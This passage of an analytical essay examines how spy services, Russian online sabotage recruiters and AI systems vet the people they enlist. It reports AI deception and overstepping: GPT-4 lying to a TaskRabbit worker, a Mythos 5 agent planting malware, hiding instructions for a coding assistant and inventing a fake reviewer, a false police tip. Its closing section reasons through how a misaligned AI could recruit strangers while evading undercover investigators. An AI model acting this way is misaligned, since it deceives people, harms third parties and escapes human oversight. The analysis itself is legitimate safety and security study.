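| 9,000 | 7,300 | 7,200 (99%) | 2,700 | 1,800 (67%) |

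In the first row, a service that rejected everyone flagged would turn away 999 genuine volunteers to stop eight false ones. In the last row, which resembles what defectors and former opponents said about the CIA's agents in Cuba and East Germany, two-thirds of the people who passed would still be double agents. A service therefore can't interpret the result without estimating how common controlled volunteers are.

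Judging people by their manner is far worse than this imaginary test. At the rates Bond and DePaulo found, an interviewer screening the original 10,000 volunteers would pass 53 of the 100 controlled ones and flag about 3,900 people, of whom 1.2% would be controlled. If Yuan and colleagues' program really caught 98% of liars and wrongly flagged 2% of honest people, a third of those it flagged would be controlled. If it were right about only 57% of each group, that share would fall to 1.3%.

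The service could test the 1,070 flagged people again. If a second officer gave an impression of each one, about 9% of those flagged twice would be controlled, up from 7.5% of those flagged once, and more than half of the 80 controlled people caught the first time would be cleared. If the service instead checked their stories against travel records, former colleagues and other independent sources, and this caught 80% of the controlled people and wrongly flagged only 1% of the genuine ones, about 74 suspects would remain, 64 of them controlled. Both calculations assume that the second test's errors are independent of the first's.

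Outside the laboratory, people seem to discover lies in much the same way. In research cited by Bond and DePaulo, people who described how they had discovered a lie told to them seldom mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. People can't report lies they never discovered, so the research doesn't show how often such checks succeed, but it does suggest that the experiments leave out the most useful evidence.

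An adversary can prepare for outside checks too. If it has planted records and briefed the former colleagues, the second test might catch only 20% of the controlled people, or 16 of the 80. A service therefore gains most by checking facts the adversary couldn't have arranged, and by asking about them before the agent learns which ones the service knows.

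## Strangers recruited online, and the undercover officers among them

Russian recruiters who advertise for saboteurs online make almost none of the checks that professional services rely on. In July 2024 reporters from five news organisations tested how closely a recruit would be questioned. They invented Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Estonian land surveyor, and gave him a family, hobbies, a profile on a Russian social network and a scan of a false identity document. Writing as Ivanov, they contacted "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot"), an account on the messaging app Telegram. According to OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), the recruiter asked for personal details and proof of identity, and asked about his military experience and whether he had ever killed anyone. By the end of the chat, the recruiter had offered him work as an arsonist and as a murderer.

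The account had advertised at least eight times in a year on a Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers. The channel was linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. One advert showed fires that saboteurs had supposedly set in Romania, though the footage came from unrelated accidents.

### From advert to arson

The recruiter told Ivanov to first practise with a petrol bomb in a forest and send a video. Ivanov would receive $10,000 or more in cryptocurrency after a real mission. When he asked for a target's address, the recruiter told him to suggest one himself, so the reporters learned what kinds of target the sponsor wanted but did not learn of any specific plan.

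Other people who posed as recruits described similar experiences at a workshop held in November 2025 by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* reports that recruiters wanted only a copy of a passport or a few personal details, verified nothing, and offered a list of jobs to choose from. Prices ranged from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for murder, with installing a camera at $400. Recruiters often didn't pay what they had promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 received a used car instead of €10,000.

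Many recruits don't know who is employing them. A senior Dutch police official, quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Foreign governments are “turning to ordinary citizens as agents* (2026), said an offer might be as simple as "Do you want to set fire to something for €5,000?"

Dylan Earl, a British drug dealer, did know. He wrote to Privet Bot and proved his identity with a photograph of himself holding his passport, according to Lethbridge News Now. CNN, which reviewed hundreds of messages from his trial, found that within days he had his first target, a Ukrainian-owned warehouse in east London. 6KBW's *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes* describes how Earl enlisted Jake Reeves, who found three men to carry out the attack. The warehouse burned on 20 March 2024. Nobody had linked Privet Bot to a particular attack when the reporters published their investigation that September,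 but Earl's trial did so. The judge remarked in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) that no Russian national had been exposed to discovery or capture.

A passport photograph and a video of a test fire help a recruiter screen out jokers and people who won't follow orders. They are much less useful for detecting undercover officers, because the police can supply a passport and film a fire in a forest. The recruiter would learn more from a serious crime, since the police would rarely let a warehouse burn to protect an officer's cover.

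### What the datasets can show

The largest public dataset comes from two research organisations, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC in Bratislava. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people involved in them. Researchers add an incident only once an investigation or other evidence lets them attribute it to Russia with confidence. Of the 41 incidents in the latest update, 29 happened before the period it covered, so a fall in the most recent figures would be poor evidence that the campaign was slowing.

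About 95% of the 172 people had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and 44 had criminal records. Nearly all wanted money. They often began with simple, badly paid tasks and moved on to more serious ones that paid better. The researchers counted Earl among the 26 with clear pro-Kremlin views, although his judge attributed his motive to greed.

The first edition of the dataset covered 110 incidents, of which 89 were carried out and 21 foiled, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's criminal army strikes Europe from within in a wave of attacks*. The resulting failure rate of 19% is probably too low because services may not disclose plots they have stopped. The rate also leaves out everyone who answered an advert and did nothing. An Estonian security expert told the reporters that recruiters were "trash fishing", with a very low success rate and very low costs.

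Nobody can calculate an arrest rate from these figures, because researchers usually learn a saboteur's name only when the police catch him. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators.

The word "disposable" may also mislead. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 low-level agents and found that more than a third took part in several operations and more than a quarter worked in several countries. Riehle (2026), in *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, wants to drop the term because it draws attention away from uncaught recruits who are moving on to harder tasks. He may be right, though by definition such people don't appear in the data. The share of agents who were reused could be too low, because some are arrested before they can do a second job, or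 too high, because each extra job gives the police another chance to find the agent.

### Killings that did not happen

A sponsor who pays on proof that a job was done can be deceived by faked proof. In May 2018, Ukraine's security service staged the murder of Arkady Babchenko, a Russian journalist and critic of the Kremlin, at his home in Kyiv. Oleksiy Tsymbalyuk, the man hired to shoot him, said he had reported the offer to the service. The Ukrainian authorities announced Babchenko's death on 29 May, and he appeared alive at a press conference the next day. Officials said the deception had given them a list of 47 other possible targets.

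Borys Herman, the middleman who hired Tsymbalyuk, claimed that he too was working for Ukrainian counterintelligence. The authorities denied it, and a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. If both men were telling the truth, two successive links in the plot would have been Ukrainian agents. Russia denied any part in the plot.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, says it did something similar with Denis Kapustin, the far-right commander of a Russian unit that fights for Ukraine. The unit announced on 27 December 2025 that a drone had killed him, but on 1 January HUR said he was alive. Meduza's *‘White Rex’ lives* (2026) reports HUR's claim that Russian services had set aside $500,000 for his assassination and that Ukrainian agents had collected the money. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's military intelligence faked the death of Denis Kapustin* reports that on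 2 January HUR released an edited film that appeared to show a drone striking him, and said the film had convinced the Russians.

The claim about the payment comes from HUR, which had a strong interest in embarrassing Moscow. The broadcaster RFE/RL couldn't verify when or where HUR had filmed Kapustin alive. It also notes that Russia had publicly offered $500,000 for information leading to his capture, so it isn't clear whether HUR meant that reward or a separate fee for killing him.

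In both cases the sponsor could have checked the news for the killing, but the people who controlled the supposed killers had also arranged the news. The Germans had done this in the Netherlands when they staged a failed raid for the newspapers to report. A sponsor can protect himself by sending a second person, unknown to the first recruit, to check. According to ICCT, the organisers of a Russian plot against a Lithuanian manufacturer in September 2024 sent a Cuban to assess the damage. This kind of check works for a burned building but is much harder for a body in a police mortuary.

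### Officers who posed as the Russians

The sponsor can also be an impostor. In March 2024 Howard Phillips, a semi-retired Englishman who had run out of savings, sent identical letters under a false name to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian embassies, offering useful information. British security officials found out and replied to him. The Winchester Crown Court sentencing remarks in *Rex v Howard Phillips* (2025) describe what followed.

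The officers had him move to an encrypted app and leave a USB stick in London containing an account of himself and what he could offer. By the time he delivered it, on 4 April, they had told him he was dealing with Russians. On 26 April he met "Dima" and "Sasha" in a hotel room wired for sound and video. They paid him £500, and he booked a hotel room and set up a phone for a supposed Russian visitor. Without being asked, he also gave them the home address and telephone number of Grant Shapps, then defence secretary, whom he had met socially, and told them where Shapps kept his plane. Police arrested him on 16 May, the day the officers gave him another £1,000.

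Phillips said at his trial that he had known all along that the men were British. The jury didn't believe him, and in November 2025 he was sentenced to seven years in prison. If he did have doubts, he had few ways to test them. He asked for money in advance as a sign of commitment, but either country's service could easily afford £1,500. The errands didn't help him either, because British officers could ask him to book a hotel room and buy a phone without harming anyone.

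### Islamic State's remote planners

Islamic State used a similar method from Syria in the mid-2010s, a comparison the ICCT–GLOBSEC researchers also make, according to DW. Its planners found supporters in Western countries through social media, then encouraged and directed them through encrypted apps. Unlike the Russians, who rely on money, they relied on their recruits' beliefs and paid most of them nothing.

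One of the planners, a British hacker named Junaid Hussain, was in touch in 2015 with Justin Sullivan, a teenager in North Carolina who was planning a mass shooting. Hussain asked him for a video of the attack. Sullivan had meanwhile confided in an undercover FBI employee he thought was a fellow supporter, and the FBI arrested him before he could act. Even if Hussain had vetted Sullivan perfectly, the plot could still have failed, because Sullivan was a genuine supporter who didn't know he was talking to the FBI.

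Researchers at George Washington University examined the cases of 71 people whom American prosecutors charged with offences connected to Islamic State between March 2014 and late 2015. In 55% of the cases, the arrest followed an operation involving an informant, an undercover officer or both. The figure covers only people who were charged, and it includes cases where the FBI already suspected someone and sent in an informant to collect evidence. It therefore doesn't show what share of the group's American contacts were talking to the government.

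An undercover operation also makes a charge much more likely. Suppose 1,000 people contact a foreign planner, and 50 of them also meet an undercover officer. If prosecutors charge 90% of those 50 and 4% of the other 950, they will charge 83 people. Undercover officers will have met 45 of those 83, or 54%, but only 5% of the original 1,000. A sponsor therefore can't work out from court records what share of his recruits the police control, and it could be far lower than the share of prosecutions that involve undercover officers.

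### What the law lets officers do

In the United States, a defendant can argue that the government entrapped him. The Supreme Court ruled in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) that prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was disposed to commit the crime before government agents first approached him. Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered illegal pornography after agents had spent 26 months writing to him under false names. The court overturned his conviction.

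The European Court of Human Rights looks more closely at what the officers did. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two undercover policemen asked a man with no criminal record to get them heroin. The court found his trial unfair because the officers had incited the offence instead of investigating in an essentially passive way, and nothing suggested he would have committed it without them.

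Phillips's barrister argued at sentencing that there would have been no offence if the security services had not been involved. The judge disagreed. Phillips had written first and had chased the officers when they went quiet. The judge thought he had arguably committed the offence by posting the letters, and she was sure he would have helped real foreign agents. But she reduced his sentence slightly because the officers' involvement had prevented the harm he intended.

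These rules matter most when officers pose as the sponsor. An officer who poses as a recruit can wait for the sponsor to propose the crime, as the reporters did with Privet Bot, but there are limits on what he can do to stay credible. He can't kill anyone. Still, breaking the law for a sponsor doesn't prove that a recruit is genuine. Britain's Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021, for example, lets certain agencies authorise their informants to commit crimes.

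### Why a sponsor might accept the risk

Weak vetting may be the better choice for low-paid jobs. Suppose 100 people answer an advert, of whom 20 would carry out an arson, five are working for the police and 75 will lose interest. A strict check might remove four of the five but also drive away half of the 20. The sponsor would lose ten arsons to avoid four exposures, so the check would be worthwhile only if avoiding one exposure mattered more to him than two and a half arsons.

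If an operation is exposed, a handler in Russia may lose little more than a Telegram account, while the recruit goes to prison. Even a failed attack can help the sponsor because, as RUSI points out, it frightens people, uses up police time and shows how the authorities respond. Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former Lithuanian foreign minister, told CNN that when the police catch one recruit, Russia "easily replaces them with several others hired through Telegram."

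A false recruit can do more damage as the tasks become more serious. If HUR's account is true, one false assassin cost Russia $500,000, enough to pay for 1,250 cameras at the workshop's price. A recruit who has worked for months may also know other people and places. Starting recruits on small jobs limits the damage but, as in the formal models of gradual trust, won't necessarily expose a false one early.

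Recruiting groups also increases the risk. Roughly 90% of the people in the ICCT–GLOBSEC dataset acted with at least one other person, and Privet Bot's recruiter told Ivanov it was a pity he was alone. If each recruit independently had a 5% chance of working for the police, a group of five would have a 23% chance of including someone who did. The sponsor reduces this risk by leaving recruitment to people like Earl and Reeves, who can approach people they know. But then he doesn't know who is in the group and depends on the judgement of a drug dealer he has never met.

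### What investigators still learn

A recruit's phone can give investigators evidence even when he knows almost nothing about his employer. Police arrested Earl in a car park three weeks after the fire and extracted 56 gigabytes of data, including 5,702 instant messages, according to Waltham Forest Echo (2025). The messages showed his contact with Privet Bot. Counterterrorism detectives took over from local officers when they learned that someone had also attacked the same company's warehouse in Madrid, so the sponsor's choice of targets had connected two groups of strangers.

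Payments can also connect recruits to one another. A blockchain analyst told the workshop about three saboteurs who had each received about $1,000 from the same broker's wallet. Investigators watching that wallet might have spotted the next recruit when he was paid. In the cases the workshop examined, the handlers hadn't used any of the common techniques for hiding the source of cryptocurrency, apparently because they preferred speed. Schuurman likewise finds that careless security sometimes exposed direct links between the recruits and Russian intelligence officers, despite the layers of middlemen.

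Most of this comes too late to stop the first attack. The authorities usually identify a handler's wallet only after they have arrested someone he paid. An undercover officer who answers the advert can start earlier, but like the reporters, he may get only a username, a price list and a request to come up with his own target.

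## How AI systems have dealt with the people they enlist

Privet Bot's recruiter asked for proof of identity, but GPT-4, an OpenAI model, requested no information about the stranger it hired in 2023. It hired the stranger during a test, in which evaluators give a system a task to see what it will do. Other evidence comes from staged trials, in which a system runs a real business while its makers or their partners watch, and from real use by customers.

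### Hiring strangers

The GPT-4 test became famous because the model lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. Boing Boing (2023) remarked that "apparently anything is possible" if you give a bot cash to use the site. The full log, in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much help the model had.

The evaluators told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. The model couldn't use a browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what was on the page. When the model planned to pass a puzzle to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker could solve puzzles.

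The worker solved one puzzle, then jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot and told him it had a vision impairment. The log contains no instruction to tell that lie. He solved a second puzzle, but it had already timed out, and the researcher ended the test.

GPT-4 picked the worker from TaskRabbit's list and sent him an email address and password within minutes of his first message. It checked his work by trying to log in to the new account, but did not check who he was. This was reasonable for a $20 errand, but an investigator in his place would have received the same login details.

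In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began offering people's labour to AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The use is real, but how much of it there is remains uncertain. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the site's own figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups and notes that the agents usually work for a company or developer. Sign-ups don't measure how many people agents have hired. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. According to Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* found that the story of autonomous agents hiring people wasn't true. The founders say in their profile at the investment firm Y Combinator that they use the service for live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat.

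At least one worker did get instructions. Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* quotes a complaint about "incessant messages from an AI employer". But an employer can repeatedly ask a worker about his progress without learning whether he also reports to someone else.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) argues that a marketplace where AI agents hire people removes an obstacle for attackers, who have had to find helpers through criminal forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts. Slow recruitment also gives a recruiter time to learn about the recruit. Jake Reeves found three men for the London arson, whereas an agent that hires through a website can judge a recruit only by a profile.

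The most thorough hiring took place in staged trials by Andon Labs, a company that puts AI systems in charge of small businesses. It gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco and a budget of $100,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that another of the company's agents, at a café, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

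These steps test whether someone can do the job. They depend mostly on what the applicant says, and the experiments on lie detection give little reason to think an interview would expose a prepared liar. Andon Labs was also the formal employer, so its people, not Luna, were legally responsible for the staff.

Felix Johnson, one of Luna's recruits, told NBC News that he had been wary of the advert because the jobs site carried so many AI scams. Luna was apparently less suspicious of him. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna also watched its employees and once tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The summary attributes the attempted hire to system errors, so the attempt is better evidence of clumsiness than of gullibility.

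### The agent that invented a reviewer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get help from people who had never offered it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could attack a simulated computer network, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model searched the open internet for a way to solve the task and tried to plant malicious code in a real project.

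The agent investigated whom it was dealing with but came to the wrong conclusion. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a developer's email address used an internet domain that the agent had also found in records on its test machine. The agent concluded from this that taking over his software, a network scanner called myNetwork, would get it into the target. The software had nothing to do with the test. Unrelated people often share an email domain, so the match was a weak clue, but the agent acted on it for more than a day.

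It used the name miraholt31 to propose a change to the program that would secretly install malware. It emailed two developers under other invented names. It also hid instructions in a bug report for the developer's AI coding assistant to follow.

Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas looking for projects to put on his résumé, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless and edited it. Then it created "Lena Brandt", supposedly a German engineer, to say that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting her comment so that she would seem independent, according to a diagram summarising its reasoning in AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes. MI5 had taken similar care to keep its agents' reports from matching too closely.

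Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code on an isolated system and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it, and both confirmed his suspicion. The project's maintainer rejected the change. Brandt's support should have counted for nothing, because she and miraholt31 were the same agent, but Demir couldn't know that. Running the code gave him evidence that didn't depend on either of them.

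The agent also briefly gained access to an isolated system that a suspicious outsider had set up to contain the malware while testing it. That access could have looked like success, but an investigator could have filled the system with false files.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. One was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other nine were all among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, as AISI's figures suggest, about one in five of that model's runs included unsanctioned actions. The rate could be much lower in other settings. Some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left online, so the runs weren't independent. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI didn't tell the agent to deceive anyone, but it didn't forbid it either. The evidence on whether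 the agent knew it was dealing with real people is mixed.

### Why persuasion does not reveal loyalty

The agent failed to persuade the maintainer, but AI systems can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral chat.

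The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 4.6 more than elite debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. In another test, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. When limited to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

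None of this shows that AI can tell who has really changed his mind. The researchers measured average changes in opinion and didn't plant anyone to pretend to be convinced, as an undercover officer could by agreeing with everything and giving the whole pound.

Persuasion can even increase the proportion of false recruits. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI. Suppose a system tries to win over 1,000 opponents of its cause, of whom 50 are officers who will pretend to be convinced whatever it says. At the study's rate, it would gain 456 genuine converts and all 50 officers, so the officers' share would rise from 5% to 10%. If a human persuader convinced 24%, the low end of the human results, the officers' share would be 18%. Better persuasion lowers that share, but it would still be 5% if everybody were convinced.

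This gets worse over time, because genuine converts lose their conviction while an officer posing as one would keep pretending. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### When people deceived the system

Anthropic's employees supplied much of the evidence on how an AI system responds to people who lie to it. In a trial that began in 2025, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Anthropic had its partner in the experiment, Andon Labs, act as the shop's wholesaler without making this apparent to Claudius.

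Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Claudius became much better at honest trade and mostly stopped having weeks with losses, but people could still fool it easily. During a vote on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence and, after more prodding, announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected to run the business.

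Another employee reported seeing people steal from the fridge. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer without looking for a second witness, and began negotiating an hourly wage. It offered $10, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius was recruiting a walk-in on the strength of his own story, and it stopped only because a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

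Anthropic had installed the AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, partly to make Claudius less generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved nearly 90% of requests to treat customers leniently. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic got better results from a fixed procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

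Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to outwit the shopkeeper in their newsroom. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the reporters talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

Anthropic describes the tricks that worked but doesn't count those that failed, so the trial gives no success rate for deception. The trial also can't show how much the newer models helped, because Anthropic changed the tools and instructions at the same time. Anthropic's employees were trying fewer tricks by the end, so a fall in successful ones wouldn't prove that Claudius had become harder to fool. Stronger models have since come out and may do better.

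*Agents of Chaos*, which used a different set-up, found that agents had trouble even recognising their owners. Agents on the chat service Discord identified an owner by display name and user ID, but someone who knew the owner's name could impersonate him in a new channel. The agents also did most of what strangers asked, unless it seemed openly harmful. An agent with secrets to keep would need to be much more selective about which requests it accepted.

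Hackers have exploited this trust in real use too. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Blaze, they persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, then used it against about 30 institutions.

### What the nearest cases lack

None of these systems secretly recruited people and directed them over time for a purpose of its own. AISI had no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing when it published its report in August 2026.

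Two other cases come close. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a test in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents co-operated with one another, not with human recruits. AI Weirdness describes a case from real use, in which an agent published a series of angry attacks on a person who had displeased it.

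| Case | Setting | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker | Test | A purpose of its own, since evaluators told it to hire someone |
| Agents on RentAHuman | Real use | Evidence that an agent was acting for itself and not for a customer |
| Luna's shop staff | Staged trial | Secrecy, since the staff knew an AI had hired them |
| Mythos 5 and myNetwork | Test | A willing recruit, and a goal beyond the assigned task |
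| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Test | Human recruits |
| The agent that attacked a person online | Real use | Any attempt to enlist him |

The online attacks also show how hard it would be to recognise a true case. Six days after the attacks began, somebody claiming to be the agent's operator denied ordering them. The operating prompt they supplied didn't look hostile, so the agent may well have started the attacks itself. But an operator who had ordered them would have had good reason to deny it, and could have supplied a prompt other than the one the agent used.

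## Whether an AI could screen its recruits for controlled agents

Nobody has seen an AI system try to work out which of its recruits were reporting to the police, so any answer is an inference from the spy cases, the experiments on lying and the recent trials.

Suppose a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend, recruits strangers over the internet to do things it can't do itself. Investigators send undercover officers to apply for the work. They also approach people the AI has already recruited and persuade some of them to keep working for it while reporting to the police. The AI never meets anyone in person, so it has to decide whom to trust from messages and whatever records it can reach.

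In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a mild version in which a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through a freelance website to set up a company and organise meetings. The user returns to find the scheme running, though he never wanted one.

### Why investigators might get in easily

A professional service usually has a way to learn about a recruit without relying on him. MI5 read the Abwehr's messages, and the KGB had Ames inside the CIA. An AI that recruits through a website may have only a profile, a scanned document and a conversation. It can't follow the recruit home, and it probably has nobody inside the police. It learns how a job went mostly from the person who did it or from other recruits, much as SOE did with its Dutch network.

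This handicap may get worse. Mulligan, the former CIA case officer, argues in his 2026 article in the agency's journal that people should trust electronic messages less by default as fake voices, images and documents improve. Case officers can instead use brief meetings and hiding places, which at least assure them that the material came from their own agent. Software could do this only by sending another recruit, whom it would also have to trust.

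Even a good test lets some controlled recruits through. In the earlier screening example, about 0.22% of the volunteers who passed were controlled. If an AI recruits n people from that group, the chance that at least one is controlled is

1 − (1 − 0.0022)ⁿ

which is about 20% for a network of 100 and 89% for a network of 1,000.

Recruits can also change sides later. MI5 could lock Schmidt up, but an AI can't stop a recruit from going to the police. The table adds this risk, using an invented figure of 1% for the share of genuine recruits who eventually inform.

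| Recruits | At least one controlled from the start | At least one later informs | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 100 | 20% | 63% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the 1% figure is about right, most of the danger comes from people who were honest when they joined, and no test at recruitment could catch them.

But the 1% could be far too high. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, which examined 303 tasks on the marketplace RentAHuman, describes an offer to pay people to set up batches of email and telephone accounts, a common preparation for fraud. Some people who saw the offer may have complained, but it drew 87 applications.

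The calculation also assumes that each recruit's chance of being an officer is independent of the others', but police will send officers only to networks whose adverts they have found, and may send several to the same one. Suppose investigators know about one network in ten, and their officers make up 2.2% of the recruits in those networks. The average across all networks is still 0.22%, but the chance that a given network of 1,000 contains an officer falls from 89% to about 10%. In that case, the chance depends much more on whether investigators know about the network than on its size.

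Informers could tell investigators where to look, if someone takes their tips seriously. In July 2026 an AI agent that Anthropic was testing sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing, as PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* recounts. The police system flagged it as spam, and no detective saw it. That was the correct result, but an anonymous message from a frightened worker who thinks a computer is paying him to photograph buildings might not look much more credible.

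### What an AI could do better than a case officer

The argument that an AI could vet recruits well rests largely on how much it could read and remember. MI5's case officers struggled to keep more than two major cases straight. An AI could compare every message from a thousand recruits with everything they had said before and with any records it could get. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), written by current and former CIA staff, bases its picture of future spycraft on substantial advances in AI's ability to combine large and varied datasets. It assumes those advances rather than demonstrating them.

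Mulligan proposes that an "AI officer" handle first contact with walk-ins, the people who volunteer. Most of them, he writes, are fabricators, dangles, deranged or otherwise unhelpful, but a station can't risk turning away the valuable ones, so it exposes its officers to all of them. After the AI's first contact, staff with no connection to intelligence could send the obvious problems away. He thinks existing technology could help with the obvious cases, but he says only that it may identify sophisticated dangles as it improves. He would also use drones to check that agents work where they claim to and meet the people they say they meet.

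A misaligned AI might have far fewer resources for screening than the AI officer in Mulligan's plan, which has the support of a CIA station, including files, colleagues and people who can check things in person. An AI that already controlled drones and cameras in every city would also have less need to hire strangers.

The same article explains how AI helps the people being vetted. Few fabricators have had the intelligence and storytelling skill to keep up a false identity for long. A language model can now supply a backstory and a steady flow of plausible reports, and can prepare a fabricator for his case officer's usual questions. An undercover officer could get the same help, and his government could also give him genuine documents, which a fabricator can't get.

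Even without AI, technology has already made informants easier to find. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes a hacker whom a Mexican drug cartel hired in 2018. He identified an FBI official at the embassy in Mexico City, obtained the official's phone records and used the city's cameras to see whom he met. According to an FBI agent, the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential witnesses and sources. The hacker apparently had no source inside the FBI, but he knew where to begin because he could see who went in and out of the embassy. An AI with a thousand recruits would have no such starting point, although checking all of them would be easier for it than for a cartel.

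Police files are not perfectly safe either. Smalley reports in *Federal judiciary tightens digital security as it deals with ‘escalated cyberattacks’* that officials feared a 2025 hack of the American courts' filing system had exposed confidential informants. The courts did not say in their statement whether it had. According to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Actor’s Hack of Court System Risks Law Enforcement Data* (2025), the intruder reached sealed records in at least three federal circuits. An AI that could break into such records might not need a human source in the police.

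However, records are much better at exposing a false past than a recent change of loyalty. An undercover officer may have invented his name and career, but a recruit whom the police turned last week can tell the truth about his name, his career and any criminal record, and has to hide only his conversation with the police.

An AI with plenty of applicants can screen them strictly, and tasks in the marketplace study drew a median of 29 applications each. But a large network would need an extremely accurate test to keep out every controlled agent. Suppose the AI rejected half of all genuine applicants in order to catch 95% of the controlled ones. About 0.1% of those it accepted would still be controlled, and a network of 1,000 would have a 64% chance of containing at least one, compared with 89% under the milder test.

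An AI has no career at stake, which should help it screen recruits. Abwehr officers protected doubtful agents to keep their postings, and CIA officers did so when their promotions depended on those agents. But an AI could have other reasons to keep a bad recruit. Anthropic attributes incidents such as the false police tip to the persistence of its software, which looks for a way around an obstacle when it can't finish a task as instructed. A system trained to get things done may find a reason to keep a suspicious recruit if dropping him would leave the job unfinished.

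A misaligned AI would also have nobody to overrule it. SCSP's white paper *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) urges American intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly, but still says an accountable human should make the final decision to recruit an agent or give him a task. A misaligned AI could get a second opinion from another copy of itself, but Anthropic's shop trial showed that a supervisor built on the same model can share its blind spots.

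### When the recruits know almost nothing

An AI might not need to vet people carefully if they had nothing to give away. Krook compares the AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only one who knows the whole plan. One person rents a van and another drives it, and neither has to know about the bank robbery. In English law such a person may be an "innocent agent", someone who doesn't know that another person is using him to commit a crime.

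The workers may not know who they are working for either. The RentAHuman study found that 99 of the 303 tasks had come through channels meant for software, yet the site labelled almost every employer "human", including the employers for all 99 of these tasks. A person could have been behind any of them, and workers had no reliable way to tell.

One of the researchers applied for a task himself. He followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot as proof, but the employer never accepted his application or paid him. An undercover officer in his place would have done the task and learned almost nothing about the employer.

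But an employer can't split every job into innocent parts. The men who burned the London warehouse would have known they were committing arson even if they had never heard of Privet Bot. Ignorant recruits also have less reason to be discreet. Someone who thinks he is doing an odd job for a small company may mention it to friends, complain online about late payment or give the police everything he has as soon as they ask.

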